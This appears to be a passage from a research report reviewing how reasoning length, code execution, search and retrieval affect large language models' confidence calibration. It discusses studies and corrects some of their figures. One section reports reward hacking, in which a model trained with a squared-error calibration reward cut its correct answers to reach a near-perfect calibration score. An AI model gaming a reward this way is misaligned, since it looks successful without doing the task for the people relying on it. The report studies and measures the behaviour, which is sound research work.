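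That explanation applies only where extra reasoning makes many more answers right. Accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed, so the rise in ECE there is probably real overconfidence. The models had no internet access, so when they didn't know a date, extra reasoning couldn't supply it but could produce a plausible guess and several reasons to believe it.

Higher effort also led to more replies that didn't follow the required format, especially on GPQA. If those replies were mostly to hard questions, scoring only the rest would make high effort look better than it was.

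Tests of newer models show little benefit from the highest effort settings. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that Brier scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 family improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but were slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Brier scores also improve with accuracy, so the improvement from low to standard may not reflect better calibration. Higher effort tended to make results more stable from run to run.

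In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities, including health statistics, and gave a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and reasoning effort. Higher effort widened the ranges, as it should for such overconfident models, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. These effects of effort are averages across several models, so they could hide improvement in one model and decline in another.

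OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any in these tests, so the results may not hold at the current frontier.

### Agreement with experts as the target

Lacombe and colleagues instead tested whether a model could identify the confidence labels given to claims in the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Many claims in these reports carry a label such as "medium confidence" or "high confidence". They removed the label from each sentence and asked a model to choose among low, medium, high and very high. A choice was right if it matched the original label.

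Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% of 300 such sentences right with thinking turned off. It did best, at 45.0%, with thinking capped somewhere between 64 and 192 tokens, and worst, at 35.7%, with a cap of 768. With the largest cap, 24,576 tokens, it got 41.7% again. To measure overstatement, Lacombe and colleagues scored the four labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model overstated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a cap of 384 tokens. They repeated the test on substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. There, overstatement rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a cap of 320 tokens, and any amount of thinking lowered accuracy.

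These figures don't measure calibration in the sense of this report, because the model never gives the probability that its own choice is right. A model could choose "high" for a sentence that experts labelled "medium" and be only 40% sure of the choice, which might be perfectly calibrated. The experts' label summarises how much evidence there was and how far the experts agreed, not whether the claim is true, and a claim with "medium confidence" may well be true. The experiment does show that a little reasoning made this model rate scientific claims as more certain than the experts did. That is a real fault in an assistant that explains science, but the model's ECE could fall at the same time.

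The early gain in accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0% is also small (10 sentences out of 300), and 45.0% was the best of many settings. The drop from 45.0% to 35.7% is larger, at 28 sentences.

Search had a far larger effect than any limit on thinking. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence limits performance on this task more than reasoning does. However, the IPCC reports are online, where each sentence ends with its label in brackets. A model that searches for the sentence could find the report and copy the label. Lacombe and colleagues describe no filter to prevent this. Accuracy near 90% suggests that copying was common, because the judgement is otherwise so hard to reproduce. A tester could check by blocking the reports or by measuring how often the retrieved text contained the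 label.

### A calibration error that is too small

Hiremath and Hiremath set budgets by prompting Llama-3.1-8B to answer directly, give two or three sentences of reasoning, work step by step, or try several approaches and check its work. They describe these budgets as roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, but did not enforce those lengths. The 47 questions were traps, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. Of 1,368 responses from this model and a larger one, only 574 were valid responses to the trap questions. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the valid responses could exaggerate a model's confidence, because a model that is unsure may be less likely to give a usable number.

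The table gives the paper's results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model ran only without reasoning. Mean confidence is the sum of accuracy and the overconfidence gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | +0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | +0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | +0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
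| Heavy | 0.739 | +0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The last column can't be right if the others are. Because ECE drops the sign of each bin's gap, it can't be smaller than the overall gap, in which gaps of opposite sign cancel:

Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ| ≥ |Σₘ (nₘ / n) × (accₘ − confₘ)| = |mean confidence − accuracy|

With heavy reasoning, the ECE must therefore be at least 0.245, but the paper reports 0.015. The reported ECE is below its minimum in every row. This could happen if the code leaves answers with a confidence of exactly 1 out of every bin. All the confident mistakes the paper lists have that confidence, and leaving them out would remove most of the error from the sum.

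The reported ECE falls steadily from light to heavy reasoning. The overconfidence gap is largest with no reasoning and smallest with heavy reasoning, although it rises at medium reasoning. Neither measure suggests that long reasoning makes this model overconfident. The model's confidence stays between 95% and 99%, so nearly all the change in the gap comes from accuracy. With so few questions, the dip in accuracy at medium reasoning could easily be due to chance.

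### Backtracking and early commitment

Reasoning could improve calibration by letting a model notice reasons for doubt. Yoon and colleagues stopped R1-Distill at different points as it reasoned about which reformer set up the Athenian council of 500. It answered Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out.

To find out which parts of the reasoning matter, they had GPT-4.1 edit the R1-Distill model's reasoning and then asked the model for an answer and a confidence based on the edited text. These are the results on TriviaQA:

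| Reasoning text | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

(The second row needed no editing, because the passage came at the end.) Removing the alternatives and the backtracking hurt calibration the most. Accuracy did not change, but ECE was slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. This is consistent with the idea that reconsidering an answer makes the model's confidence in it more accurate. But the edited text contained only material that supported the final answer. The result therefore shows that one-sided reasoning causes overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence on whether more backtracking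 than usual would help.

Non-reasoning models can benefit in the same way. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning into GLM-4's prompt, and GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, with only a small change in accuracy.

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a mechanism that works in the opposite direction. In their model, the first few tokens of the reasoning commit the language model to a hypothesis, and each later token tends to agree with what is already there. Stated confidence depends on how consistent the text looks. If the first hypothesis is wrong with probability ε, and confidence c(B) rises with the budget B, then

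overconfidence gap at B = c(B) − (1 − ε)

Accuracy doesn't depend on B, because the answer was fixed at the start. With ε = 0.4, a rise in confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 would increase the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.10 to 0.35.

The authors present early commitment as an idealisation, and their data fit it poorly. Accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 74% with heavy reasoning, so the model must often have abandoned its first answer. They point out that the model gave the same wrong answer to the question about A, B and C with no reasoning and with light reasoning, both times with full confidence. This is weak evidence, because the question has only two possible answers. Early commitment may still describe some runs. A tester could look for it by recording the answer at several points during reasoning and checking whether confidence rises on questions where a wrong answer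 never changes.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer, along with any reasoning, and chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four question sets, the stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

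Stated confidence could show the same pattern even if it were a real estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer with confidence below 60%, its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, but even an excellent estimate predicts correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49, about chance). The check is less convincing for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer token captures less of their uncertainty.

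If reasoning mainly strengthened commitment, the difference should be larger in reasoning models. It was 0.16 in reasoning models and 0.13 in the others, a gap that is not significant. Kumaran didn't vary the length of reasoning within a model, so the finding explains why stated confidence can diverge from correctness but doesn't show whether more tokens increase the divergence.

There is some evidence that working on a problem can make a model falsely certain. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. Confidence stated afterwards was often better calibrated. But on logic problems, Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, so its confidence became less accurate on average and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

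The purpose of the extra reasoning may matter more than its length. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, which had to judge the answer without changing it. Average ECE rose slightly when they simply asked the copy for a confidence, but fell when they asked it to find flaws, with the largest drop on SimpleQA. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, so asking for criticism doesn't reliably improve calibration.

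### Natural, chosen and forced length

Reasoning can be long because the question is hard, because someone chose a high effort setting, or because a tester intervened to extend it. The relationship between length and calibration differs across these cases, and only the last two can show the effect of extra length.

Zeng and colleagues looked at natural length on science questions. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and with lower confidence. ECE stayed roughly flat up to about 10,000 tokens and then rose somewhat for the smaller models. It would be a mistake to conclude that the extra tokens lowered the accuracy, because hard questions draw longer reasoning. These invented figures show how misleading the comparison can be:

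| Question | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, natural length | 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Hard, stopped early | 1,000 | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| Hard, natural length | 8,000 | 50% | 70% | +20 points |

On the hard questions, the additional 7,000 tokens halved the gap, even though a tester who sees only the natural lengths would find that longer runs are more overconfident. Natural length can still be a useful warning, since an unusually long run gives a user some reason to trust the answer less. The models' confidence also tends to fall on these runs.

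When a model answers the same questions at different effort settings, a change in calibration is caused by the setting, though the model may use most of the additional tokens on the hardest questions.

When Yoon and colleagues forced runs to stop after each tenth of their natural length, the reasoning models' calibration on factual questions mostly improved as the reasoning went on. R1-Distill's ECE on NonambigQA was 0.359 with no reasoning and 0.195 at its natural end. The non-reasoning models showed no steady improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning at all. Adding "Wait" to extend the reasoning past its natural end brought no reliable further gain. (Jurayj and colleagues, who also forced the length, found that confidence in right answers kept rising with the budget, but they measured it by token probabilities.)

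This difference in range explains much of the apparent conflict between the first two studies. The gains Yoon and colleagues report occur between no reasoning and the point where the model would stop on its own. Mei and colleagues compare low and high settings that both include reasoning, so most of that gain may already be present at the low setting. In both studies, reasoning past a certain point adds little when it no longer changes the answers.

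Results conflict on whether longer reasoning improves calibration on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, more reasoning effort made o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worse calibrated, and training on reasoning text did the same to small Qwen models, but DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. Differences in how confidence was reported and how often models declined to answer can't fully explain this, because Mei's team compared each model with itself. A direct test would run large and small models on the same obscure questions at several effort levels, require an answer every time, and collect confidence both as a number and as a labelled band.

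## Whether code execution and retrieval improve calibration

Search can supply facts that a model never learned, and code can replace long calculations in which the model might make mistakes. Both tools often raise accuracy, but their effect on calibration is less clear. Most studies of search find that models are still far too confident when they are wrong. The evidence on code is more limited but somewhat more favourable.

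### Opposite effects in a small model

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared search and code execution directly. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on factual questions with a search tool and on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The model worked first without tools, then with a prompt that offered the tool, and finally after reinforcement learning that trained it to use the tool. To see how the tools affected confidence, they averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

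| Questions and tool | Tool use | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong | Estimated overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | None | 15.5% | 0.879 | 0.72 |
| | Prompted | 34.3% | 0.901 | 0.56 |
| | Trained | 43.1% | 0.948 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA, search | None | 18.7% | 0.859 | 0.67 |
| | Prompted | 22.4% | 0.911 | 0.69 |
| | Trained | 27.4% | 0.967 | 0.69 |
| AIME 2024, code | None | 12.2% | 0.968 | 0.85 |
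| | Prompted | 4.4% | 0.915 | 0.87 |
| | Trained | 18.2% | 0.868 | 0.69 |
| MATH-500, code | None | 63.4% | 0.971 | 0.34 |
| | Prompted | 48.6% | 0.913 | 0.43 |
| | Trained | 77.0% | 0.890 | 0.12 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates ECE by subtracting accuracy from the confidence on wrong answers. This is exact only if the model was equally confident in its right answers. For the trained model, the paper reports ECE values of 0.528, 0.699, 0.692 and 0.151 on the four sets, and the estimates are close to these.

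Xuan and colleagues conclude that search makes a model more overconfident and that code makes it less so. With trained tool use, confidence on wrong answers rises with search, from 0.879 to 0.948 on Natural Questions, and falls with code, from 0.968 to 0.868 on AIME 2024. But the estimated gap between confidence and accuracy over all questions doesn't follow this pattern. With search, it shrinks on Natural Questions, because accuracy nearly triples and confidence was already too high to rise by as much, and it hardly changes on HotpotQA. Prompted code use widens the gap on both mathematics sets, because accuracy falls by more than confidence does. The clearest improvement in the table comes from training the model to use code, which raised accuracy and lowered confidence on wrong answers.

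The choice of questions also matters, because even a calibrated model can become more confident on questions like those that Mei and colleagues' models got wrong at every level of effort, provided its accuracy rises too. This could explain part of the rise in confidence with search. It can't explain the fall with trained code use, where accuracy also rose, so that result is more reliable.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the questions, because the model used search only on facts and code only on mathematics. The two trained versions also learned by different methods. Giving one model both tools on the same questions would be a better test. The model is also very small, and it was bad at using code before it was trained to. Prompting it to write programs cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 by almost two thirds, much as a calculator hurt the small Llama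 model that Wu and colleagues tested. A larger model that already programs well might show a different pattern.

Training made the model less overconfident, but it was still poorly calibrated on AIME problems. It stated 87% confidence on the ones it got wrong every time, and its ECE on AIME was higher than the search model's on Natural Questions.

### What a program and a search return

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, a clear sign that something is wrong. But a search nearly always returns pages, helpful or not, and these tend to share words with the query. They suggest that the model treats this overlap as evidence and the search itself as a sufficient check.

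The prime-counting question shows how each tool can mislead. Suppose a model has to count the primes between 10,000 and 11,000, but its program counts all the primes up to 11,000. The program runs without an error and returns 1,335, which is the correct count for the wrong range. The model could notice the mistake by comparing this result with a rule-of-thumb estimate of about 108. A search might return a page stating that there are 1,229 primes below 10,000, which is true and relevant but not enough to answer the question. A model that reports 1,229 with 95% confidence has mistaken this related figure for the answer.

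Code execution should help calibration most when the model usually makes mistakes in the arithmetic, and least when it usually makes them in setting up the problem. Search should help most when a page states the answer outright. Xuan and colleagues didn't test their explanation, but the records of runs that use code would allow a test. If error messages are what lowers confidence, confidence should fall much more in runs where a program failed than in runs where every program finished.

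### Training for calibration with tools

Xuan and colleagues also tried to train the overconfidence away. One reward they tested, from earlier work on models without tools, gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.09 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, only slightly less, so this reward gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. The paper's own reward gives 1 + β(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −βq² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence and β is the weight on calibration, which the paper allows to differ between right and wrong answers. The best policy is still to state p, the actual chance of being right, but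 the expected reward is now p + βp². With β = 1, the 30% answer earns 0.39.

These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model with search:

| Reward | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, ECE | SimpleQA Verified, accuracy | SimpleQA Verified, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Accuracy minus squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
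| Their own reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The squared-error reward produced an almost perfect ECE on SimpleQA Verified but cut the number of correct answers by more than a third. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing the task well. Their own reward improved calibration considerably and accuracy slightly.

The improvement carried over to new conditions. The model's ECE fell more on SimpleQA Verified, which was not in the training data, than on Natural Questions. The models had trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but they were still better calibrated than the versions trained for accuracy alone when Xuan and colleagues switched to live web search. Training a code-using model with the same reward lowered its ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, which is still very poor. So overconfidence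 with tools comes partly from training that rewards only right answers.

### Browsing agents on hard questions

Most of the evidence that search worsens calibration comes from tests of web browsing. OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) uses questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 such questions for the Chinese web and asked for a confidence with every answer. They report that adding search raises calibration error, and that OpenAI saw the same trend in BrowseComp. Their evidence is one comparison between DeepSeek-R1 without search and DeepSeek's search product in "Deep Think" mode. The table adds a second comparison, which assumes that the product's standard mode ran DeepSeek-V3.

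| System | Search | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23.2% | 59% | 82% |
| DeepSeek (Deep Think) | Yes | 7.6% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.7% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek (Standard) | Yes | 4.8% | 66% | 71% |

The last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy to calibration error, which is right if the system was overconfident at every level of confidence. On that assumption, search made both systems less confident, so these figures don't support the idea that search inflates confidence. V3's calibration error fell, but R1's rose because its accuracy fell by more than its confidence did. This suggests that poor search results can mislead a model into wrong answers without lowering its confidence enough to match.

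The design of the comparison also puts search at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues rewrote any question that DeepSeek and GPT-4o could both answer easily with web search, so they partly selected for questions that were hard for DeepSeek's search product. That product made only one round of searches per question, and most of these questions need several. The grading prompt also sets any missing confidence to 100%. If the same rule applied to the search products, which Zhou and colleagues found less reliable at following instructions, it would have made them look more overconfident than they were.

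OpenAI's DeepResearch, a product that searches repeatedly before it answers, had the highest accuracy in the test (42.9%) and a calibration error of 9%. OpenAI's o1 model without browsing had a calibration error of 52%. DeepResearch's result shows that a system can browse the web and still be fairly well calibrated on hard questions, but the difference between the two errors doesn't measure the effect of search because they come from different systems.

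Other browsing agents are much worse calibrated. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the open models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp. Among answers with 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53.33% were right. But more confident answers were much more likely to be right. Accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than double the overall average above 95%.

Ou and colleagues used this ranking by letting an agent try again whenever its confidence was below a threshold. With up to ten attempts and an instruction to avoid its earlier answers, gpt-oss-120b improved from 33.8% to 54.5% accuracy, using 3.87 attempts on average. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. Confidence can therefore be useful for deciding when to search again even when it is inaccurate as a probability.

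Part of the overconfidence may come from the prompt, which told the agents to assume that every question has an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. An agent that has to present its best guess as a finding may also state higher confidence in it. Ou and colleagues didn't test a milder prompt or run the models without browsing.

In *K-BROWSECOMP*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 questions about Korea, with the same search engine and a cap of 10 searches per question.

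| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Searches when right | Searches when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 0.319 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 0.379 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 0.271 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 0.177 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 0.566 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With the same search tool, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4-mini's ECE was more than twice as high. GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate model but was less well calibrated than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So calibration with search depends heavily on the model.

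All five models searched more on the questions they got wrong, probably because those questions were harder. Using up the search budget is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, as is an unusually long chain of reasoning. A tester could check whether the model's confidence is lower in such runs.

Lee and colleagues ran the models only with search, so their figures don't measure how search affected calibration. A paired test like that of Han and colleagues, but which also records confidence, would show whether the findings from small and older models hold for the strongest ones.

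### Whether the passages contain the answer

Browsing tests measure both how well a model finds useful pages and how well it judges them. Researchers can test the judging alone by supplying the passages themselves. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models of about 7 billion parameters short factual questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. They used a LLaMA model for English and a Qwen model for Chinese. The table gives Brier scores for one of their stated-confidence prompts and for agreement among 16 samples.

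| Passages supplied | English, stated | English, agreement | Chinese, stated | Chinese, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| 1 relevant, 9 irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| 1 relevant, 19 irrelevant | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.075 |
| 5 relevant, 5 irrelevant | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.242 | 0.150 |

Providing ten passages, one of them relevant, greatly improved all four scores compared with providing none. Doubling the total to twenty improved the score for stated confidence in English but made little difference to the others. Having five relevant passages instead of one helped in English and hurt in Chinese. Stated confidence varied more erratically than agreement, so the choice of confidence method could change a tester's conclusion about retrieval.

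The scores leave out questions that the model declined, which matters most when all the passages are irrelevant. In a fuller set of results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model declined 2.7% of questions when given no passages, 36.3% when given ten irrelevant ones, and none when one of the ten was relevant. With only irrelevant passages, it declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered from memory. Of the questions it did answer, it got 16.8% right, down from 41.1% without passages.

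Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in Brier score from a relevant passage. With one relevant passage, Qwen2.5-7B was right 86.3% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.079. Stating 86.3% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.118, so the model's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without passages, its Brier score was 0.245, slightly worse than the 0.242 it would have scored by always stating its average accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that the models were mostly underconfident with a relevant passage, except on questions they knew nothing about, and strongly overconfident with only irrelevant passages.

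A correct passage doesn't protect a model from bad ones beside it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two others. The added passages were irrelevant, related but insufficient, or in support of a wrong answer. Passages supporting a wrong answer did the most damage. On two question sets, they raised ECE by an average of 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% for a reasoning model of the same size. (The paper uses percentages both for relative changes and for points, so the exact size is unclear.)

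The models' average confidence stayed about the same when the passages contradicted each other, even though contradictions are an obvious reason for doubt. Average confidence went up when the passages were irrelevant or merely related, so extra text seems to have made the models more confident even when it added nothing.

The effect of added documents on confidence varies by model. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models gave to their chosen answer on medical multiple-choice questions. Placing three unrelated documents before the question raised Phi-3.5's average probability on wrong answers from 0.51 to 0.80, but slightly lowered Llama-3.1-70B's. These are older models, and their answer probabilities may not match the confidence they would state in words.

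Liu and colleagues then trained models to judge each passage before answering, with rules to ignore irrelevant passages and to fall back on memory if the passages conflicted or none helped. Training on about 2,000 examples reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE over four question sets from 0.411 to 0.266. Putting the same rules in the prompt without training reduced it to 0.314. Training on the answers and confidences without the judgements gave 0.353, which suggests that assessing the passages contributed to the gain. Training with the judgements also reduced Llama's ECE on passages from a real retriever, from 0.472 to 0.193.

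Under the rule about conflicts, a model falls back on memory whenever two sources disagree, so it may discard a reliable source because of an unreliable one. That may be reasonable for a model that can't tell them apart, but a system with access to dates, authors and publishers should be able to do better.

### Forecasts with better information and worse calibration

Search can change a model's answer to a factual question. Forecasting is a useful contrast because the event being predicted is the same with or without retrieval.

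In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to forecast 216 past events from Polymarket, either from memory or with an archive of Reddit posts written before a cutoff date. Retrieval lowered the Brier score for eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, from 0.234 to 0.179. Retrieval also raised the number of models that beat 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, from three to six.

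Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automated judge found strong evidence in the archive for the outcome that actually occurred, which favours retrieval. Retrieval helped most with sports and awards, where people had posted concrete facts in advance. Even with this selection, it did harm on some topics, most of all entertainment, mainly on questions about whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models working from memory usually predicted that. Models with the archive retrieved enthusiastic posts from fans and often changed a correct forecast to a wrong one.

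Lu and Zhang (2026) report baseline runs with a different result in *The Corroboration Illusion*. They tested two small models on 500 resolved questions, with and without a news archive. In one version they also told Qwen to consider base rates and filtered the articles more strictly.

| Model | News | Mean forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.33 | 0.183 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
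| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.49 | 0.343 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cautious version | Yes | 0.39 | 0.242 | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes-3-8B | No | 0.42 | 0.270 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes-3-8B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.750 |

With news, the models were better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but their ECE and Brier scores were worse. Only 15% of the events happened, and in every row ECE is almost exactly the mean forecast minus 0.15, so nearly all the calibration error comes from forecasts that were too high overall. News raised them further. Lu and Zhang found that the average forecast rose with the number of articles retrieved, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. The cautious version removed much of the overestimation that news added and had better discrimination than the ordinary version.

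The mix of outcomes probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Ye and colleagues balanced their questions so that about half the events happened, and on such a set an average forecast near 0.5 produces almost no overall gap. The same average produces a large gap when 85% of the answers are "no". Tests of settled claims could have the same problem. If searching for a claim tends to turn up text that seems to support it, a model with search will lean towards "true". This bias could go unnoticed on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims but would show up on a set of mostly false ones. Testers should therefore report the share of true claims along with the score.

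### Fixed collections and live search

The documents behind a search tool can matter as much as having the tool. When Xuan and colleagues tested their search models on SimpleQA Verified with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the 3-billion-parameter model trained only for accuracy got 34.8% right, with an ECE of 0.610. With live web search, the same model got 76.2% right. If it had then stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been 0.238, so most of its overconfidence would have disappeared without it getting any better at judging which of its answers were right.

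The old Wikipedia copy often lacks what the model needs, so testing with it measures how the model behaves when search fails. Testing with live search measures how the model performs when the answer is usually available, but some of the pages it finds may reproduce the test, as may have happened in the experiment by Lacombe and colleagues.

Results can also depend on the search engine. When Lee and colleagues switched search engines on a sample of 100 questions, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 29% to 17%, while another model's rose from 12% to 15%. They didn't report calibration for these runs. If Gemma's average confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence gap would have grown by 12 points even though the model was the same.

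A fixed collection avoids such changes. Ye and colleagues chose Reddit for their archive because its monthly snapshots stay the same even if someone later edits or deletes a post. For settled questions, a tester can also mark in advance which documents contain each answer, then easily compute separate overconfidence gaps for runs where the model read such a document and runs where it didn't. Measuring how often each kind of run occurs in practice requires live search.

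## Whether confidence is asked before, during or after the work

A tester can ask for a model's confidence before it starts on a question, partway through, or once it has an answer. Before the work, the model has to forecast how well it will do with a budget it hasn't used yet. Afterwards, it has to judge one particular answer. Finlay and colleagues, who developed the CALIBER training method, write these as two conditional probabilities. With the budget made explicit, they are

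before: P(answer is right | question, budget)

after: P(answer is right | question, reasoning, answer)

The first covers all the answers the model might give under that budget, and the second covers only the one it gave.

### One question, ten attempts

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times under the same budget and gets it right six times. Before any one attempt, the best forecast is 60%. After an attempt, the right confidence may be 95% if the model reached the same result by two routes, or 10% if it lost track of a case and settled for an answer that doesn't quite fit.

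The claim "this attempt will end in a right answer" stays the same throughout the attempt, so Good's rule for dynamic probabilities applies, and the forecast should equal the average of the later confidences. Suppose a calibrated forecast is 60%. If six attempts end at 95% confidence and four at 10%, the average is 61%, which is close enough. If all ten end at 95%, the later confidences are far too high.

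The natural target for the forecast is the success rate over repeated attempts, and the target for the later confidence is the correctness of the one answer. Mixing up the two does more damage in one direction than in the other. If s is the success rate, p the forecast and c the outcome of a single attempt (1 or 0), then

E[(p − c)²] = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

With s = 0.6, the last term is 0.24 whatever the forecast. Scoring a forecast against a single attempt therefore adds noise, but the best forecast is still 60%, and the noise averages out over many questions. Scoring confidence stated after an attempt against the success rate does change the best response, because the model then does best by stating 60% every time, even when it has good reason to think its answer is wrong.

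The success rate also depends on what counts as success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a question together with a way of generating answers, and considers several such ways. For the question above, a single attempt succeeds 60% of the time. If attempts are independent, the most common of five answers is right at least 68% of the time, and at least one of the five is right 99% of the time. A prompt that asks only for the "chance of success" doesn't specify which of these the tester means.

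### Forecasts that respond to new information

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to forecast whether they could answer a question. They added an extra output for this probability and drew 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Each label is the outcome of one attempt, but the best single prediction for all 30 copies is two thirds, the success rate. (A high success rate doesn't always mean knowledge. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four when asked for any composite number up to 100.)

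On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated forecasts of whether it would answer correctly. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it gave itself an 18% chance of being right. The forecast rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the model had not been trained on forecasts with articles attached. Short articles raised forecasts more than long ones, probably because the answer is easier to find in them.

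Hints for school mathematics problems had similar effects. The more of a correct solution the model was given, the higher its forecast tended to be. Hints from failed solutions produced lower forecasts than good hints but still partly misled the model, and hints from a different problem lowered its forecast. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but these results don't show that 78% was the right number once the model had the article.

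Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a forecast reflects what the particular model knows or just how hard the question is. They compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average forecast was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it alone got right. The models had only a little self-knowledge, so a large part of the forecast probably reflected general difficulty.

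### Training both kinds of confidence

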